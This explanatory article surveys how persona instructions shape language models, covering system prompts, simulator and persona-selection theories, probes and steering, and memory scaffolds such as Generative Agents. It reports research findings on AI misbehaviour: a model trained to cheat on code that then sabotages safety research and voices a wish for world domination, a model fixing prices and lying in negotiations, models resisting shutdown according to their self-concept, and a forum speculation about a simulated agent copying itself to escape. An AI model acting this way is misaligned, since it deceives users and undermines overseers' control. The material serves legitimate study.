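# Prompting language models to act as goal-directed, human-like agents

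## What a persona instruction is and what it acts on

A persona instruction is text in a language model's prompt that specifies who the model should be. It can be one line, such as "You are a cardiologist", or a full biography with a childhood, a profession, friends and a manner of speaking. Companies use persona instructions to turn a general-purpose model into a tutor, a companion or a customer service representative. Social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents, and many users assign a profession because they hope for better answers. Developers also combine them with goals, stored memories and the ability to take actions, and the resulting system may plan, act and talk much as a person in that position would.

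*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, distinguishes three kinds of persona. Demographic personas specify a group or type, such as an occupation, an ethnic group or a personality type, and the model relies on statistical stereotypes to play them. Character personas are figures with a documented life, such as a historical figure or the hero of a novel. Developers build individualized personas from one user's data and keep updating them. The categories overlap, and a Socrates who tutors one particular user in philosophy belongs to all three.

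### From text prediction to a chat model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots generate all their text by repeating this process. During pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) until it predicts a very large body of text well. The resulting network is called a base model.

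Predicting text well requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution. A model must be able to multiply to continue it correctly. Another example is a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David, who has been trying to get the same job for months. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them wants and knows.

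A base model has no settled identity, but a prompt alone can turn it into a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model then produced what such an assistant would probably write next. The sample conversations changed which continuation was probable without changing the model's weights, and a persona instruction works in the same way.

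Developers then train the base model further, in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the behaviour developers want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards correct answers in areas where a program can check them, such as mathematics or code. The result is a chat model with a default character, the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues regard as another persona the model enacts.

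A reasoning model has had additional training to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then fits each line to that answer. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the coffee bean. The written steps may not be an accurate record of how the model arrived at its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that developers typically reward only the correctness of the final answer, which does not ensure that the steps reflect the actual cause of the answer (their "faithfulness"). The private thoughts that a persona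 writes down in character may be unfaithful in the same way.

### The system prompt

Most persona instructions sit in the system prompt, text that the developer or deployer of a chat model places before the conversation and that applies throughout it. The network receives the system prompt, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any tool results as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. Developers train models to give these parts different weight. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces the usual order of privilege, from highest to lowest, as system messages, user messages, the model's own outputs and tool results. Under this order, a model should not obey a command hidden in a web page that a tool returns. OpenAI calls its version of the ranking the "Chain of Command" and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it determines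 which instructions apply in a given situation.

Neumann and colleagues also collected 1,309 system prompts, most of them from public repositories, and sorted their contents into seven topics: "AI Role & Identity", capabilities, communication style, safety, technical operation, values and response quality. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports that over 90% of the prompts in this collection contain role and identity instructions. In prompts for a single purpose, such as a German teacher for beginners, more than 40% of the text segments dealt with the role. A persona is therefore rarely the only instruction in a prompt. A typical developer message in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* opens with "You are playing the role of a math tutor", then describes the user as a ninth-grade algebra student and adds a rule about what not to tell.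 If removing the whole message changes the model's behavior, the role may have had little to do with the change.

The wording varies as much as the content. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common types of prompt for personas from particular social groups, including direct address ("You are a..."), the third person ("Think of a..."), an interview format, an explicit list of attributes, and a bare name such as "Ms. Garcia" from which the model has to infer the rest. Some research prompts demand much more. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) requires the model to speak from the character's experience, share insights unique to the character, and never reveal that it is an AI, even when asked directly.

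In the notation of *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), a chat model is a probability distribution

π_θ(y | x, c)

over responses y, given a user's question x and a system prompt c, where θ stands for the model's weights. A persona instruction changes c and leaves θ alone. It can thus supply whatever information it contains, and it can make some learned patterns more probable and others less so, but it cannot teach the model cardiology. The notation also keeps the requested persona apart from the persona that the model in fact expresses, since the same c may have a strong effect on one model and hardly any on another. Developers who want a more lasting change can train the weights on data for one role, or they can intervene in the model's internal activity while it generates text.

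Some evidence suggests that the range of available personas originates in pre-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and looked for the main dimensions along which internal activity differed between roles. For one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, they could repeat the analysis on the base model by feeding it the chat model's answers, and the dimensions were nearly identical. One model is weak evidence for a general claim, but the finding fits the idea that a persona instruction draws on distinctions the model learned before it was trained to be an assistant.

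### Persona, goal and scaffold

The persona instruction needs to be kept apart from two other ingredients that often come in the same package. A goal instruction specifies what outcome the model is to bring about, and it works with or without a persona. A scaffold is the program around the model that stores memories, calls tools and feeds the results back, so that the model can act over many steps. An invented example in three versions shows how they differ. The plainest version is a bare question:

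> A 58-year-old man gets a tight feeling in his chest when he climbs stairs. It passes after a few minutes of rest. What should happen next?

The next version adds one sentence:

> You are a cardiologist. A 58-year-old man gets a tight feeling in his chest when he climbs stairs. It passes after a few minutes of rest. What should happen next?

The long version resembles the prompts in demonstrations of human-like agents:

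> You are Hanneke Vos, 54, a cardiologist at a district hospital in Groningen. You grew up above your parents' bakery and you talk plainly. In your second year as a doctor you sent a man home with "heartburn", and he died that night.
>
> Your goal is to get this patient the right test within a week, without admitting him.
>
> Your memories: On Monday he phoned and told you the tightness began in the spring. On Tuesday his resting heart tracing was normal. The first free exercise test is in nineteen days.
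>
> Before each action, write down your thoughts. Then choose one action: phone the patient, order a test, book an appointment, or call a colleague.
>
> A 58-year-old man gets a tight feeling in his chest when he climbs stairs. It passes after a few minutes of rest. What should happen next?

If the long version yields a much better plan than the bare question, the Hanneke Vos persona may still have contributed nothing, because each part of the prompt could have improved the plan without it.

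| Part of the long version | Ingredient | What it could change by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Name, age, bakery, plain talk | Persona | Tone and self-description |
| The patient who died | Persona, with a goal implied | Caution, readiness to order tests |
| The right test within a week | Goal | Which plan counts as a good one |
| The list of memories | Scaffold | The facts available, such as the waiting time |
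| The order to write down thoughts | Scaffold | The quality of the reasoning |
| The list of actions | Scaffold | Whether the output has effects outside the conversation |

The last row depends on software. If no program recognises "order a test", places the order and adds the result to the next prompt, the long version is only a long question, and the "action" is a phrase in the answer. Memory depends on software too. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts a part of an agent's identity as active only when it is in the text the model is currently processing, where it can affect what the model writes next. If the program drops the dead patient from the prompt to save space, his death can no longer make Vos cautious, even if it is central to her biography.

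A fair test of the persona would delete Vos's name and history and keep everything else. This is hard because a persona tends to imply goals. A cardiologist presumably wants patients to live, whether or not the prompt mentions it. Much of the literature on agents builds this overlap into its definitions. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) defines the persona description to include values, goals, relationships and commitments. *Deep Persona* (2026) gives the character hidden motivations that guide its behaviour but that it never puts into words. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, treats the agent's "profile" as a module separate from memory and planning, yet it predicts that an agent with a security-minded profile will favour safer plans, as an agent with a safety goal would. *L3M* (2026), which describes a program for running agents, makes a sharper distinction: "A persona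 is a role rather than an agent." The program assembles the system prompt from the persona's files, a description of what the agent may do, and operating instructions. Combining persona and goals may be harmless for designers, and perhaps even sensible, but it confounds any attempt to measure what the persona contributes.

### What "agent" and "human-like" mean

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "agent" to mean a system designed to pursue goals, usually ones that a user has stated in ordinary language, with tools and little supervision. Both "agent" and "human-like" describe behaviour. An agent takes steps, checks the results and carries on. Human-like output resembles what a person in the same position might say or do, such as recalling last Monday's phone call or keeping to an opinion.

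Neither word implies that the model experiences anything. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan considers a chatbot that responds to the threat of a shutdown with apparent fear. He argues that the simplest explanation is that the chatbot is playing the role of an AI under threat, a stock figure of science fiction that must appear many times in its training data. Words like "fear" and "desire" are still useful for describing the role, and using them doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

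Language models also produce human-like output without being assigned a human persona. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They attribute such episodes to the many human characters in the training data. Experiments on personas therefore need a comparison with the default Assistant, whose behaviour already has human traits.

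### Judges, probes and steering

Many studies of personas produce far more text than people can read, so researchers have a second language model grade it. Lu and colleagues used such a judge to sort each answer into one of three classes: fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing (the model still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role) and no role-playing. A model that calls itself a language model and then gives excellent legal advice does not count as fully role-playing a lawyer, because the classes measure only how completely the model adopts the character. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3 and had people check the scores blind. They cite earlier findings that model judges match human preferences on broad comparisons, but vary in reliability from task to task and do worse than humans at recognising which character is speaking.

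Other methods measure the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from these numbers, such as whether the model is in a given role. A related method takes the activations under a role prompt and subtracts those for the same question under the default prompt. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can measure how far the model's activity lies along it. These methods can detect a role that is barely evident in the text. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that models given an occupation rarely expressed it fully when answering questions from other fields, although it was still detectable in their activations. However, a probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model does.

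Researchers can test for that part by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text and checking whether its behaviour changes, preferably alongside a control run with a random direction of the same size. In experiments by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, steering without a role prompt raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points on a small Qwen model, but by at most 7.0 points on a small Llama model, whose role directions had passed the same tests of stability and distinctness. Steering alone did not express the role more clearly than an ordinary role prompt on either model. Stable and distinct role directions are therefore weak evidence that those directions control the model's behaviour.

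### Ability, effort and voice

A persona could change what a model can do, what it tries to do, or how it sounds, and these are easy to confuse. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's accuracy on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems under a range of personas and found that it ranged from 28.6% with the worst persona to 46.0% with the best. This gap may not reflect a difference in underlying capability, because the weights were the same throughout and a model that acts as a kindergartener and gets algebra wrong may only be following its instructions. A model's underlying capability is what it can do when someone asks plainly and it uses its abilities in full. The test for an expert persona is whether the model solves problems with it that it fails without it.

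Accuracy and characterisation can also move in opposite directions. When Oh and colleagues trained the same model with rewards for correct answers, its mean accuracy across personas rose from 42.5% to 46.8%, while its role-play consistency score fell from 3.19 to 3.06. The drop is small, but it illustrates why a test of role-play cannot replace a test of skill.

Effort needs its own measure, goal-directedness, which is how far a model uses its capabilities towards the goal it was given. For example, the invented cardiologist's prompt contains a deadline of one week and a waiting time of nineteen days. A model might write in her plain voice, recall the man with "heartburn" and reason correctly about angina, but still drop the goal by booking the test in nineteen days, after the deadline. The evidence therefore needs to show whether a persona changes what a model can do, what it tries to do,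 or only how it sounds.

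## Theories of who is acting when a model plays a person

Suppose the model in the invented example writes, as Hanneke Vos, "I'm ordering the exercise test today." The word "I" could refer to the character, to the chat model's Assistant persona playing her, or to the network that produces both. If only Vos wants to help the patient, removing her from the prompt removes that wish. If the Assistant is playing her, some of the Assistant's habits should appear in her behavior. If the network has aims of its own, knowing the character would not be enough to predict what the system does.

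### The simulator account

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus published "Simulators", an essay that compares a text-predicting model to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine how any situation develops. A model that repeatedly extends a text likewise determines how the text continues, whether it is about a smuggler planning a route, two people quarrelling or the weather. Janus calls the model the simulator and the things it produces in the text simulacra. Some simulacra have goals, but the simulator does not share them and can just as readily continue a story in which the smuggler gets caught.

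Janus thinks people are mistaken when they see one prompt fail and conclude that the language model lacks the ability. This is like concluding from one student's failed exam that the laws of physics have not mastered the course material, when the same laws also govern the students who pass.

The claim that the simulator has no goals rests on how base models learn. In pre-training the network only predicts existing text, so it is never scored on the effects of text it wrote itself. An agent that wanted accurate predictions might steer conversations towards predictable topics, or resist a shutdown to keep predicting. Pre-training rewards neither. Janus therefore also rejects the milder idea that the model is an agent who loves playing roles. That idea assumes the same player is behind every role, and Janus had seen no evidence of one.

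In the essay, Janus proposes the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of competence up to its own. A persona instruction can therefore give the model almost any goal to act out and lower its performance as far as the character requires, but it cannot raise performance above what the network can do. An expert persona could still help when the most likely continuation of a question asked without a persona is a mediocre answer.

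The argument is strong for base models but much weaker for the models that people usually give personas to, because reinforcement learning has the network write whole answers and scores them, which pre-training does not. Even a simulator with no goals may produce a character with dangerous ones. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses whether such systems are a cause for worry. One of its possible answers is that a pure simulator is not, but one that successfully simulates an agent may be.

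### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Nature*, 2023) adopts the distinction between simulator and simulacra to settle how to describe what chatbots do. It is natural to say that a chatbot "knows" or "wants" something, and sentences that avoid such words tend to be clumsy, but taken literally the words exaggerate how much the system resembles a person. The paper therefore applies them to the character the chatbot plays, as Shanahan does with the chatbot that seems to fear a shutdown. The chatbot resembles an actor who plays a frightened man without being in danger.

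The paper points out a flaw in the comparison with an actor. An actor studies a part in advance, while a language model is not committed to one character. At any point many characters are consistent with the text so far, and Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as holding all of them in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over characters. Each new sentence rules some of them out. The model is more like an improviser who discovers the character while speaking.

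The paper explains this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot has only the visible conversation to go on, so it generates answers consistent with its earlier ones. When the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user regenerates this last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. The paper notes that a private note with the object's name would remove the effect. Reasoning models have room for such notes.

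The same should hold for everything a biography leaves open. The prompt for Vos does not mention a brother. If a user asks about one, she may have a brother in one sample and be an only child in the next, and whichever answer enters the conversation constrains what follows. A longer biography fixes more details in advance. But the account implies that no biography fixes the role permanently, because the conversation keeps adding to the description and can overwrite it. A user can lead the model, on purpose or by accident, into a role its developers never intended.

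Shanahan and colleagues treat apparent deception similarly, distinguishing three ways a chatbot can say something false. It may make something up. It may play an honest character while its weights contain outdated information, like a model from before the 2022 World Cup final that names France as the reigning champions. Or it may play a liar. They propose telling these cases apart by behaviour alone. Invented answers should vary widely when regenerated, whereas an honest error should stay nearly the same. A lie may also be stable, but a good liar has to adapt to the listener. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, so an investigator who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the deception.

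The paper explains apparent self-awareness in a similar way. The training text contains many characters who say "I", most of them humans with bodies, hopes and a fear of death. A model that continues human-like dialogue will tend to produce such a character. It is less obvious what the character would try to save, since a chatbot has no single body. The paper suggests it could be the hardware, the computation that serves all current users, the instance in one conversation, or a stored copy of that instance's state. Each amounts to a theory of what the self is, and the conversation narrows down which theory the character acts on.

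A later experiment supports the view that such theories can guide a model's choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Separate versions were taught that it refers to the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues stated what counts as the same individual and when that individual ends, but expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve ending one of these things. Compared with the original model, every version more often rejected the loss of what it had learned to identify with, by between 8 percentage points (the goal) and 52 (the running process). Rejection of the other losses mostly became less frequent.

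The versions that identified with their weights also approved a shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical copy would take over, but in only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. The original models approved 47% and 58%, respectively. So the description of the self seems to have affected which events the models treated as a loss. The results concern stated preferences, because all the choices were answers to written, one-turn scenarios without tools. Hao and Ho also changed the weights rather than the prompt, so a persona instruction with the same content might have a smaller effect.

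#### When a role-played goal has real effects

Shanahan and colleagues warn that if a model can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions can still have real consequences. A user who is defrauded loses money even if the model was only playing a fraudster.

In the cardiologist example, the scaffold places the order when the model writes "order a test", whether Vos, the Assistant or nobody wanted the test. Any scaffold that carries out a model's output works the same way, whichever theory of agency is correct.

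However, taking one action is not the same as pursuing a goal. A character could announce that it wants to survive, send a single email and then forget the matter. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation with more sustained behaviour, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Because the goal came from the instructions, the simulation shows what a goal instruction can do, but not whether a goal that is only part of a character would have had the same effect.

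### The persona selection model

The role-play paper deals with base models and says it is unclear how further training affects its account. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, proposes an account of that training. In this theory, pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant becomes more knowledgeable and helpful but remains a character that the network enacts.

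The longer version of the theory treats post-training as a way of updating beliefs on evidence. A base model implicitly gives some probability to each hypothesis h about what the Assistant is like. When developers train it to give answer y to request x, the hypotheses that predicted this answer gain weight. Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

To illustrate how strong the effect can be with invented numbers, suppose the model gives a 1% probability to a malicious Assistant and 99% to a decent one. A malicious Assistant would put a security hole in the code half the time, and a decent one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. After one training example with a security hole, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to about 34%. If the request had asked for insecure code, either Assistant would probably have complied, so the probability would have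 stayed near 1%.

Experiments on generalization show this pattern. Marks and colleagues report that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, it did not express this desire. Other researchers found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Training on statements alone can also change a model's behavior. A model trained on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" replied in German when told to act as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

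The behavioural evidence consists of traits that developers had no evident reason to train. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It chose making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, and the model's playing a character borrowed from existing text explains the choice better.

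Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, provides further support. One internal feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the model withholds information and when it processes stories about people who hide their thoughts. In GPT-4o, a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters strongly controls the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. The Assistant Axis study found nearly identical role dimensions in a chat model and its base model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotional content from base models as accurately as from chat models. This last result agrees with the persona selection model, but it would also be expected under the simulator account, so it does not help decide between them.

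Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased. Features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it learned later, in which case the published findings would exaggerate the amount of reuse. Marks and colleagues also use the theory to explain behaviour that is not human-like. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, denied it in its reply and then confirmed it again. They suggest that the network was trying to portray a coherent character and failed. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, few observations of behaviour can refute it.

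#### What the theory predicts for an assigned persona

A persona instruction, on this theory, is more evidence about who is speaking. It works on a distribution that post-training has already concentrated around the Assistant. *R²A* (2026), a paper about training models to follow personas, builds on the theory and separates two steps:

π_θ(τ | x, p) = ∫ q_θ(z | x, p) · P_θ(τ | x, z) dz

Here x is the task and its context, p is the text of the persona instruction, z is a possible persona and τ is the resulting behaviour. The factor q_θ gives the probability that the model settles on persona z, and P_θ gives the probability of behaviour τ given that persona. A persona instruction can therefore fail because the model settles on the wrong persona, such as a television doctor when the prompt describes Vos, or because it settles on Vos but lacks the knowledge of cardiology to play her well. The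 formula describes behaviour and does not require the network to have separate parts for the two steps.

The theory also predicts that a designer who adds one vivid detail to a character may get several other traits along with it. If cheating on code suggests malice, then the story of the patient who died may suggest a doctor who orders too many tests, apologises often or distrusts her own first impression, even though the prompt mentions none of this.

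#### Whether anything acts behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open how complete the theory is and describe a range of possibilities. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a disguise. At the other end, the network resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. Between these is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A router could learn, for example, to bring in a livelier persona whenever the user seems bored. The system would then pursue the user's attention even if none of the characters cared about it.

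Some of their observations count against the strongest versions of both extremes. Without the usual chat format, Claude models mostly continue text as a base model would and show no sign of a coherent hidden agenda. But the Assistant's preferences can affect text that is not the Assistant's. In one test, the researchers wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin came up heads and one it dislikes if it came up tails, then had the model continue the message. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

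This could mean that the network itself has acquired the preferences. It could also mean that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters, in which case Vos would probably inherit some of them. Marks and colleagues do not think the observation settles the matter.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked more directly for a persistent agent. They had the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks as the default Assistant, and trained a probe on the model's activations to predict how much the model favoured each task. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. A prompt for an evil persona reversed the order, moving the difference (harmful minus harmless) from −4.52 to +1.15. Steering along the probe's direction also controlled the choices of six other personas, whose average rate of choosing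 the favoured task went from about 5% to about 95%.

The personas share part of the machinery for forming preferences, but their preferences can be quite different. If a single agent with fixed preferences were playing every persona, probes trained on different personas might have converged on those preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. A more complicated hidden agent remains possible, because their probes can only detect preferences that appear as a simple direction in the activations, and the transfer to the evil persona was weak (a correlation of 0.24 with its actual preferences).

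### The self-modelling objection

The accounts so far treat both the Assistant and a historical figure as characters that the network can produce. The philosopher David Chalmers disputes this. In a Twitter exchange quoted in the forum essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he wrote that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", and that the two differ even in behaviour and function. Jack Lindsey, who co-authored the persona selection model, replied with the example of a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth. He found it a little odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. One could say that it realizes its own conception of Kennedy, but to Lindsey this begins to sound like role-play again.

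Lindsey then considered what might set the Assistant apart. Post-training could have given it a special status, though he regards this as an empirical question and sees much evidence against it. Or the difference could be that Kennedy existed outside the model, while the Assistant has only ever been the model's conception of it.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires. He takes the quasi-agent to be a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the stored phone call with the patient would be part of what makes the speaker the same from Monday to Tuesday.

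*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* defends the asymmetry by comparing how well each role fits the evidence available to the model. A model playing Kennedy cannot telephone his wife or sign a cheque, as the real Kennedy could. If it acts in the world and sees the results, it will soon find that they do not fit the role. Its own output can also reveal the mismatch, since Kennedy did not know every common programming language. The Assistant role fits much better, because an AI that takes itself to be an AI assistant will find users, files and a Python interpreter where it expects them.

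Developers can choose many of the Assistant's traits freely. Before Anthropic picked the name Claude, for example, there was no fact about what the model's name was. But the training text contains a great deal about how language models work, and reinforcement learning lets the network act and observe the results. The essay argues that these sources push the network towards a self-model that is accurate as well as convenient. It proposes a thought experiment, apparently never tried, in which a model is told that it is Kennedy and then trained at length on programming tasks. The author doubts that the resulting system would take itself to be a president living in the 1960s.

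A reader's comment below the essay raises what may be the best objection, which is that the network could correctly infer that it is a language model, that language models can produce many characters, and that the present one is Kennedy. A Python interpreter would then surprise Kennedy but not the network, which could know what it is and still play him. The Assistant has also made false claims about itself. After extensive post-training, Claude still wrote about its ancestors and claimed to be wearing a blazer, so any pressure towards an accurate self-model has left obvious errors in place.

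The scaffold further complicates the prediction. Vos has no body, but her list of actions lets her phone a patient and order a test, and the program returns results that suit a doctor. Her situation would fit her character almost as well as the Assistant's fits the Assistant, unless a task required a physical action such as walking down a corridor. If the self-modelling account is correct, the stability of a human persona should depend on how well its surroundings match the character, and a designer can control much of that.

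### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts overlap so much that ordinary good role-play supports all of them. They come apart on more specific observations:

- A character states something that the model would normally reject, such as a date that was correct in 1962. If a separate actor is playing the part, the actor's own answer should still be present in the internal activity and should affect behaviour elsewhere. If the character is all there is, its belief should take over that function. Merely finding both answers with a probe proves little, because a reader of a novel also keeps track of what is true and what the hero believes. Studies of whether role-playing models believe what they say have to deal with this problem.

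- Some preference persists under every persona, including personas that should oppose it. This would favour an agent behind the characters, or at least leakage from the Assistant. The coin-flip test points in this direction and the preference probes mostly do not.

- The program regenerates an answer about a detail that the biography leaves open. Different answers, each consistent with the conversation, would support the picture of many characters in superposition. The same answer every time would suggest that the model had already settled the detail, although a very probable guess would look the same.

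- An impossible character and a possible one work with the same tools for the same number of steps. The self-modelling account predicts that Kennedy will give way sooner than an AI assistant with an equally detailed biography. If the role-play account is right that only the text matters, the gap should disappear once both conversations contain equally strong reminders of the role.

- Developers compare versions of one model after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. A growing resistance to false identities would fit the self-modelling account. Goal-directed behaviour that no longer varied with the persona would count against the persona selection model, whose authors are themselves unsure whether it will hold as post-training grows.

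## Demonstrations of agents built from a persona, a goal and a memory

Developers can build an agent around a persona without settling which of these accounts is right, but they also need a scaffold to keep Hanneke Vos acting beyond a single reply. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic model as a language model plus a scaffold, which they call a "harness". The developers of the best-known demonstrations put most of their effort into the scaffold.

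### Early forum experiments

The forum post *Agentic GPT simulations*, which its author labelled highly speculative, starts from the view that GPT models output likely next words and pursue no goals of their own, but will act as a person with particular goals when asked to. The author expected such characters to become more faithful as models improved, and held that a simulation of an intelligent agent is no different from the agent itself. A character that realised a model was simulating it might then pursue its goals in the real world, prevent the simulation from ending and copy itself to other computers. The author also saw an opportunity, since a model simulating a safety researcher might have similar goals to that researcher.

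The post reports no experiment and does not discuss what keeps a character acting over time. A character in a short story acts on its goals only until the story ends.

In 2023 a forum user with early access to GPT-4 tried to build an agent around it by hand. The user told GPT-4 in the system message that it was the reasoning part of a larger agent, comparable to the prefrontal cortex. An older model, text-davinci-003, served as the agent's "id", the source of its unconscious wishes. GPT-4 had to end every message with either a prompt for the id or a question for the human operator, who copied text between browser tabs and answered questions about the outside world. GPT-4 could also add facts to a list in the system message. This list served as long-term memory, because older messages dropped out once the conversation exceeded about 8,000 tokens.

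This setup gave GPT-4 no name or life story, but the output still resembled an agent's routine. GPT-4 asked the id, an older model, for its deepest desires. The id answered with acceptance, love and respect, which GPT-4 saved as a fact and began planning how to achieve. The answer was unsurprising, because the id was continuing a prompt in which GPT-4 had just listed personal growth and meaningful relationships as examples of goals. GPT-4 then asked the operator for advice, and when the operator mentioned AI alignment research, that became the next project. The operator found the system easy to steer, but noted that it worked much less well, or not at all, with GPT-3.5.

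### The memory of a generative agent

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) replaced the human operator with software. They filled Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with 25 characters, all run by the same chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Verbs such as "goes" and "decides" are shorthand when applied to these characters. Park and colleagues compare the characters to animated Disney figures and say that their behaviour does not imply genuine agency.

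Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's paragraph describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. It also lists the neighbours he knows. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory, so the persona supplies the character's first memories. The character's summary of who he is can change as more memories are added.

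Park and colleagues call this record the memory stream. Every entry is a sentence in ordinary language, with the time of its creation and the time when the program last retrieved it. Most entries are observations of what the character did or saw nearby, down to an empty refrigerator. The full stream was too long for the model to read, and summarising all of it gave bland results. When an interviewer asked Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's café, what she was passionate about, the answer drawn from such a summary mentioned collaborations on events and cleanliness. The program therefore selects entries by a score before it calls the model:

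score = recency + importance + relevance

An entry's recency score shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved it. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program creates the entry, such as 2 for cleaning up a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. For relevance, the program converts the entry and the current situation into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It then rescales all three values to between 0 and 1 and adds them.

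Without rescaling, recency would barely affect the ranking, because a memory unused for 48 hours still keeps 0.995⁴⁸, or about 79%, of its recency score. After rescaling, the least recently used memory scores 0 and the most recently used scores 1, so recency can count for as much as importance does.

Two of the paper's examples, joined together, give the path of a single memory:

1. At breakfast, Eddy tells his father that he is working on a composition for his music class. The program stores this in John's stream.
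2. At 4:56 in the afternoon John is back from work, and the game reports that Eddy is taking a short walk in the garden.
3. The program searches John's stream for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. With invented scores, the composition might reach 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.0, while John's own breakfast reaches 0.7 + 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.9 and stays out of the prompt.
4. The model condenses the results. Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition, and he likes to walk in the garden when he thinks about music.
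5. A new prompt combines this summary with a description of John, the time and the observation, and asks whether John should react. The model suggests asking about the composition.
6. The program rewrites John's plan from that moment on, and another prompt generates his question to Eddy.

The biography includes the facts that Eddy is John's son and a music student. The rest comes from the stored conversation and from the program that retrieved it at the right time.

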